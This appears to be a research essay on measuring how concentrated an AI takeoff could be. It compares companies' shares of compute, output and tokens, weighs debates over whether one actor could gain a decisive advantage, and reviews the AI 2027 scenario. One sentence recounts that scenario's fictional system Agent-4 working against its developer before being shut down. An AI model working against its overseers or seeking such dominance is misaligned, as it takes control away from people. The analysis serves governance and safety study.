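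A commenter, diegocaleiro, thought the standard was still too high because armies are a small part of the economy, and a project might need only enough resources to match those of the northern hemisphere. It could also steal wealth faster than the rest of the world created it. Christiano replied that AI seemed better suited to production than to war, so other people were more likely to confiscate a rich company's assets than the company was to take theirs. He thought a company could more realistically gain a large share through a sudden change in what was valuable. If AI research became the most important resource in the world, a company with 0.01% of all resources at today's values could end up with 90%. He considered this unlikely too, especially if people saw the change coming.

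Other commenters discussed the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Some objected that the Spaniards' diseases and local allies accounted for much of their success. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have human allies too. If so, an actor's own resources can be a poor guide to its power. An actor with a harmless-looking 5% of the world's military strength would have a majority if it could direct allies with another 46%.

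A country might also become militarily dominant while its share of output is still modest. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that AI could make older militaries hopelessly inferior within years, even without "godlike advances". He also expects the leaders' GDP to far exceed their rivals', but allows up to a decade for this.

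But a majority of output may also be too little. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that advanced AI would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either. Davidson accepted that his essay had overlooked this, but replied that a country so far ahead would probably develop technology that could disarm its rivals.

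An AI with half of world output might still be unable to attack a country with a few hundred nuclear missiles. This weakens a suggestion in the comments on Kokotajlo's 2021 post *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The commenter proposed half of world output as an upper bound on what an AI would need, because it could then win by brute force.

### Could a head start be enough?

Kokotajlo originally concluded that a small actor, even a single project, might gain a decisive advantage in a gradual takeoff. He thinks that since the industrial revolution, a 30-year lead in technology has been enough for such an advantage. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, the equivalent lead is 0.3 to 3 years, and leads of that length are fairly common today.

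*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that this argument was wrong because a lead measured in years shrinks when everybody speeds up. Suppose a project has 300 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals find 100 a year. The project is then three years ahead. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, the rivals will find those 300 ideas in less than four months. To be three years ahead at the new pace, the project needs 3,000 secret ideas. It might accumulate them if it made most of its progress alone, but this would be very hard if 90% of its progress came from public discoveries that helped its rivals just as much.

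Both a leader's share of research and its head start therefore matter. Kokotajlo guessed that if one company did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough. He imagined the company gaining control of a government through lobbying and activism rather than by fighting it.

Others think a short lead could be enough by itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Aschenbrenner's view that in a rapid intelligence explosion, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". By contrast, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a decisive advantage may require a substantial lead, which is difficult to build because catching up is easier than advancing the frontier.

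Kokotajlo went further in the comments on Davidson's essay in 2025. He thought even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the world if it had a six-month lead and progress ran at 100 times its normal speed, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it. Such a lead would equal 50 years of progress at the normal speed. But he withdrew one version of the example, in which the United States had more than ten times Israel's compute, because the Americans would catch up quickly. So even on his account, a small actor needs enough chips to keep its lead.

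Davidson guessed that a six-month lead at the time when software was improving fastest might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. But he expected the followers to get equally good AI once software progress slowed.

Existing companies might also demand a large part of the gains. ASML, for example, could refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML, bribe its staff or steal its data. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because such companies keep their secrets offline and in people's heads. He also expected replacing ASML's machines to take many months.

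In their exchange, Davidson and Kokotajlo both returned to a version of the 50% threshold. Davidson accepted that a leader could outgrow the world if, within six months of the software slowdown, it held more than half of all physical capital, weighted by its usefulness for further growth. Kokotajlo expects industry to grow fast enough for this, while Davidson finds it hard to know. Both gave more than a 5% chance to an extreme case in which AI designs and builds nanoscale robots in under three months.

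### A cut-off or a degree?

A cut-off is convenient because forecasters can bet on whether a company will pass 50%, and regulators need fixed lines, as in merger law, to decide whether to act. Davidson's model also seems to make half a natural turning point. In that model, when the rest of the world trades as one economy, a country eventually wins if it starts just above half and loses if it starts just below.

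But growth has to stop at some point, so "eventually" may never come. The next table shows what Davidson's equation gives if growth stops when world output has increased tenfold.

| Country's starting share | Share when world output has grown tenfold |
|---|---|
| 40% | 11% |
| 49% | 40% |
| 51% | 60% |
| 60% | 89% |

The final share changes fastest when the starting share is near half, rising about ten points for each extra point of starting share, but it doesn't jump. A country that starts with 51% ends up much closer to one that starts with 49% than to a country that dominates the world.

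The available data are also too imprecise to show whether an actor near a sharp threshold is above or below it. The 90% interval for OpenAI's compute runs from 28% below the central estimate to 25% above it. The same relative error around a share of 50% would give a range of 36% to 63%, even if the world total were known exactly.

A cut-off also leaves out where a share started and how fast it rose, so a company that went from 1% to 49% in three months would count as evidence of a global takeoff. It is better to report locality as a degree, with 50% as one important point on the scale.

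Governments may still want to set a share that triggers some response, but that share should depend on how fast the actor is pulling ahead. To go from 20% to 50%, an actor must quadruple the ratio of its share to everyone else's combined. That takes two years if the ratio doubles every year but only two months if it doubles every month, in which case a government should probably start to act before the actor reaches 20%.

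### A standard form of statement

A claim about locality should specify the actor, the quantity measured, the world total, the actor's starting and final shares, and the duration. The table puts the main arguments in this form and adds OpenAI's growth in 2025 for comparison, calculated from Epoch AI's estimates.

| Claim | Quantity | Starting share | Final share | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
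| Hanson's local explosion | Capacity at a key task, then total resources | Tiny | Over 50% | Hours to months |
| Davidson's country | World output | Over 50% | Over 99% | Not fixed |
| Davidson's company | Physical capital | 0.25% | Over 50% | Nine months |
| Christiano's billion-dollar team | World output | 0.001% | About 9% | Not stated |
| Kokotajlo's company | Strategically relevant research | 30% | Not stated | Several years |
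| OpenAI in 2025 | AI compute sold | 6% | 9% | One year |

Forecasts can use this form too. Someone might give a 2% chance that one company's share of the world's physical capital will rise from under 1% to over 50% within a year, and a 10% chance that it will rise to over 10%. People who disagree about which of these outcomes count as "local" could still compare their probabilities.

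## When do the measures disagree?

Six companies each lead on at least one measure of locality. Google owns the most AI chips, and OpenAI probably uses the most. DeepSeek's models process the most tokens on OpenRouter, Nvidia earns the most from AI, and Anthropic has the highest-scoring model. ASML is the only maker of a machine that all the others depend on.

| Measure | Leader | Size of the lead | Date | Reliability |
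|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute owned | Google | 25%, against Microsoft's 17.5% | End of 2025 | Fair |
| AI compute used by a developer | OpenAI | 11%, against Google DeepMind's 10% | End of 2025 | Too uncertain to rank the two |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | DeepSeek | At least 24% | October 2026 | Exact, but for one unusual service |
| AI cognitive labor | Unknown | Unknown | | No usable data |
| Economic output, all AI companies | Nvidia | Revenue equal to 0.39% of world output | November 2026 | Good accounts, but revenue overstates output |
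| Economic output, AI developers | Anthropic | Revenue equal to 0.07%, against OpenAI's 0.04% | October and November 2026 | Good, though the two count revenue differently |
| Capability lead | Anthropic | 93 days over the best open-weight model, but roughly level with OpenAI on Epoch AI's index | December 2026 | Good for released models only |
| Market concentration | None | No company has half of model usage, cloud revenue or AI chips owned | 2025 and 2026 | Depends on how the analyst defines the market |
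| Independence from suppliers | Probably Google, among developers | Designs its own chips and owns data centres | 2026 | A judgement, with no common scale |
| Control of an essential input | ASML | 100% of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | 2026 | Good |

Google and OpenAI lead different compute rows because Google rents many of its chips to other companies, while OpenAI rents chips from others. If the measure counted only chips that a developer both owns and uses, Google DeepMind would come first, and OpenAI and Anthropic would be close to zero because they rent nearly all of their chips.

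OpenAI leads in compute and Anthropic leads in revenue. OpenAI has probably kept its lead in compute, so the ten months between those figures probably don't explain the mismatch. Epoch AI cites testimony in which Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its compute bill for 2026 at $50 billion, while Anthropic spent about $19 billion in the first nine months. Anthropic therefore seems to earn more from each chip, although part of the revenue gap arises because it records the full price of sales made through cloud companies.

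DeepSeek leads in tokens because OpenRouter attracts customers who want cheap open-weight models. Nvidia leads in income because AI developers compete for its chips and pass much of their revenue on to it.

Measures can disagree even when they use the same data. Epoch AI's ownership data put Chinese companies at just over 5% of the world's AI compute in H100e. EU 2031's *Compute Forecast* reports that China's share in the same database is 11.5% when measured in gigawatts. The difference suggests that Chinese companies' chips do less computation per watt.

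### One laboratory under slow and fast growth

A hypothetical laboratory rents 15% of the world's running AI compute and serves 10% of the world's tokens. Its software is six months ahead of everyone else's, and it produces $60 billion of value added a year, or 0.05% of world output.

Under slow growth, everyone's software efficiency doubles every year. A six-month lead puts the laboratory half a doubling ahead, so it gets 1.41 times as much out of each chip as its rivals do. Its share of effective compute is (0.15 × 1.41) / (0.15 × 1.41 + 0.85), or 20%.

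Under fast growth, the laboratory's software efficiency starts doubling every month, and its rivals follow the same path six months later. The laboratory's share of effective compute passes half after a little over two months. After six months, the laboratory gets 64 times as much out of each chip as its rivals do, and its share is 92%.

The table also assumes that the laboratory's stock of chips grows at the same rate as the world's in both cases. Under slow growth, the laboratory keeps releasing its best models, and its output grows by 47% a quarter, as Anthropic's revenue did in the third quarter of 2026. Under fast growth, it stops releasing models and moves half of the chips that serve customers to its own research. It charges customers more for the remaining service, so its output stays the same.

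| Reading | Today | Slow growth, after six months | Fast growth, after three months | Fast growth, after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of running compute | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Share of tokens served | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Lead in released models | 6 months | 6 months | 3 months | None |
| Share of world output | 0.05% | 0.11% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Share of effective compute | 20% | 20% | 63% | 92% |

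An outsider who saw only the first four rows would conclude that the laboratory did better under slow growth. Under fast growth, its shares of compute and output stay flat, its share of tokens halves, and its public lead disappears as rivals match the last model it released. Only its share of effective compute rises, and outsiders can't measure that.

Outsiders could still notice the change early if the laboratory had to report how many chip-hours its best internal system needs for a standard research task. That figure would start falling within weeks. The laboratory's output would rise only after it sold its new systems or used them to make something else, and its share of compute would rise only after it used the proceeds to buy and install chips.

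The laboratory rents its chips, so their owners could also take them back. Suppose the owners move half the chips to the laboratory's rivals after three months of fast growth. The laboratory's share of effective compute falls from 63% to 44%, but software improvements bring it back above 50% within two weeks. If the owners did the same under slow growth, the laboratory's share would fall from 20% to 10% and stay there, because its rivals' software would be improving just as quickly. In either case, losing every chip would reduce its share to zero.

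### Why the readings come apart

In this example, chip counts miss the laboratory's progress because they leave out software, and public benchmarks miss it because the laboratory withholds its models. Measures can also disagree without any secrecy or sudden progress.

The actor with the most of a resource may not be the one adding the most. By Epoch AI's median estimates, DeepMind had the most compute of the three largest developers at the end of 2024, OpenAI added the most during 2025, and Anthropic's compute grew by the largest percentage.

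| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | Added in 2025 (H100e) | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,163,000 | 3.8 times |
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,357,000 | 4.5 times |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 981,000 | 5.7 times |

The ranking for 2024 is very uncertain, since DeepMind's 90% interval runs from 214,000 to 775,000. But stock and flow also differ in the later data. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, while Dylan Patel estimates that they took about 30% of the compute added in 2026.

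Suppliers can also change a developer's share of output without changing its AI. If the hypothetical laboratory's landlords raised its rent by $30 billion a year, its value added would fall from $60 billion to $30 billion and its share of world output from 0.05% to 0.025%. The landlords' share would rise by the same amount. Ranking AI projects by output would then make the laboratory seem half as important, although its models and chips had not changed.

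Copying has the opposite effect, because it changes a developer's relative capability without changing its compute or, at first, its income. Suppose the laboratory's rivals steal its software after six months of fast growth and cut their lag from six months to one. The laboratory then gets only twice as much out of each chip as they do, and its share of effective compute drops from 92% to 26%. Under slow growth, the same theft would cut its share only from 20% to 16%, so security matters much more to a leader when progress is fast.

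### The AI 2027 scenario

AI 2027, a forecast scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors released in April 2025, contains many of the same disagreements. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain as it automates its own research. Other companies start three to nine months behind. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement by one of the co-authors (Dean 2025), estimates the leading company's share of the world's AI compute while it trains each new model.

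The scenario measures research speed with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier includes the time experiments take but excludes progress from adding more compute, which the co-authors think accounts for about half of all AI progress.

| Model | Training period | Leader's share of world AI compute | Research speed multiplier |
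|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 6% | Not stated |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 9% | 1.5 in early 2026 |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 14% | 3 in January 2027 |
| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | 16% | 10 in the second quarter |
| Agent-4 | August to December 2027 | 18% | 50 in the third quarter |
| Later systems | End of 2027 | About 20% | 2,000 in the fourth quarter |

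Between Agent-1 and the end of 2027, the ratio of OpenBrain's compute to everyone else's grows about 2.5 times, while its research speeds up more than a thousandfold. Dean forecasts that OpenBrain's revenue in 2027 will be $140 billion, or about 0.12% of world output. So when OpenBrain develops superintelligence, four-fifths of the world's AI compute and nearly all of the world's economy are still outside the company.

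Even the compute figure overstates how many chips do the decisive work. Dean expects the company to run its AI researchers on 6% of its compute, or about 1% of the world's, and the experiments they design on another 35% of its compute. The share serving customers would fall from 33% in 2024 to 13%, but the company would grow so much that the chips serving customers would still increase from about 75,000 to 2 million H100e.

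The multiplier compares OpenBrain's speed with its own speed without AI, not with its rivals' speed. AI 2027 gives figures for comparing OpenBrain with its rivals in August 2027. OpenBrain then has 20% of the world's compute (slightly more than in Dean's table), American companies together have 70%, and China has 10%. One company, DeepCent, uses nearly all of China's compute. OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute and a multiplier of 25, compared with DeepCent's 10.

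DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, which would be a small gap at today's pace of research. If DeepCent needs two months at its own speed to close the gap, the gap equals 20 months of research without AI. If instead OpenBrain took two months to open the gap, it could be as large as 50 months. DeepCent is this close partly because Chinese spies stole Agent-2 in February, which improved DeepCent's software but gave it no more chips.

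In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain's share of compute grows while it loses its lead in capability. OpenBrain finds evidence that Agent-4 has been working against it, shuts the system down, and trains a safer but less capable one. The US president then makes OpenBrain's five closest American rivals sell it most of their compute. OpenBrain's share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%, but by December DeepCent has caught up in capability.

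The takeoff would seem to have become much more local to someone tracking compute, but global to someone tracking the capability lead. The lead describes the present, while compute is a better guide to what happens next. AI now does all the research in both countries, so China's leaders fear that OpenBrain's fivefold advantage in chips will soon give it a lead they can't close.

### How the forecast has held up

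Some of Dean's forecasts can now be compared with real figures. Dean expected companies to have 18 million H100e by the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of about 20 million sold. OpenAI had about 9% of that total, the same share Dean expected the leading company to have. Dean also expected the leader's annualized revenue to reach $50 billion by the end of 2026, and Anthropic's had reached $81 billion by October.

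The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that compute growth was mostly on pace with the AI 2027 scenario, though the size of the largest training runs may not have been. But AI was speeding up research less than the scenario predicted. The group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping research in early 2025, and its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the scenario.

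The group still has little evidence about the size of the speed-up. For *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that AI makes programmers at leading companies twice as fast. His estimate is between the speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times found in a METR study, which METR thought was too low, and the average of 4 times from a survey of Anthropic staff. Compute estimates are much less uncertain. The top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's compute is less than twice the bottom.

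Dean describes the forecast's figures for the world's compute and its distribution as uncertain but informed, and its division of compute within the leading company as a best guess. Dean also assumes, for illustration, that OpenAI stays in the lead, and suggests treating the leader's figures as a description of the top one to three companies. This makes the figures weaker evidence of locality, because three companies with 20% each would be close rivals.

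The multiplier is also a poor guide to how long an advantage will last. AI 2027 describes a field that ordinary research would exhaust in five to ten years. Research at 100 times the normal speed would exhaust it in 18 to 37 days, and at 2,000 times in less than two days. If rivals reached the same limit a few months later, everyone would have equally good software, and who could do more would again depend on shares of compute. To stay ahead, the leader would need to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting one before rivals caught up.

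The scenario's predictions about China have been partly accurate. It put DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026, which the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls roughly right, although the Epoch Capabilities Index showed a gap of only four months. The update says the index probably understates the gap, because a four-month lag implied that China already had a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which seemed false. The scenario also has China merging its AI companies into one project, but this had not happened, so China's share of compute still belongs to several competing actors.

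The co-authors have also changed their forecasts of when and how quickly a takeoff will happen. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a leading company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the group's newer scenario, *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless governments intervene. The group's model now includes the time needed to train a new system before a company can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

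### One index or a profile?

A single index of locality would be easy to track each quarter. It would also make it harder for companies to quote whichever measure made them look least dominant.

Combining estimates can work well when they concern the same quantity. The AI Futures Project predicts when AI will automate programming by extrapolating from revenue, time horizons and the speed-up of programmers, then taking a weighted average. Kokotajlo found that the three methods gave nearly the same answer and became somewhat more confident in it. But a company's shares of compute, tokens and output aren't estimates of one quantity, so averaging them doesn't cancel their errors.

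An average can be badly misleading in the case of the hypothetical laboratory. Under fast growth, the average of its shares of compute, tokens and output falls from 8.4% to 6.7% in six months, while its share of effective compute rises from 20% to 92%. Even if effective compute could be included in the index with equal weight, the index would rise only from 11% to 28%. Using the highest reading instead of the average would reflect the laboratory's rise, but it would also give ASML a permanent score of 100%.

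The choice of weights can also change the result. The AI Futures Project combined its grades into an overall pace of progress, expressed as a percentage of the pace in AI 2027. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, averaging by category gave 58 to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group had reasons to prefer the first method, but an index of locality would require many more such choices, and there is no agreed way to make them.

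Measures can share a scale without being merged into one number. Akimitsu uses HHI scores to put the layers of the AI supply chain on one scale, though researchers usually report them in different units. Averaging the scores would hide the differences between layers. The average for model usage, cloud computing, high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and lithography is about 4,970, roughly the score of a market with two equal firms, but none of the five markets looks like that.

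Multiplying measures makes sense when there is a reason for the formula, as with effective compute. Nobody has a similar reason to add a company's share of tokens to its share of world output.

Listing each measure separately is more informative than combining them into one score, and the pattern across measures can help explain why some of them changed. Suppose a laboratory's share of tokens and its public lead are both falling. If its internal research is growing quickly, it may be withholding its best systems, but if that research is flat, it is probably falling behind.

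But a profile is easier to quote selectively, and officials could argue about it until it was too late to act. They could avoid some of this by choosing the measures, dates and triggers in advance. For example, a government might investigate any developer that passed 20% of the world's running compute, or whose best internal system doubled its efficiency relative to rivals' systems within a quarter. The hypothetical laboratory would never meet the first condition, but under fast growth it would meet the second after about five weeks.
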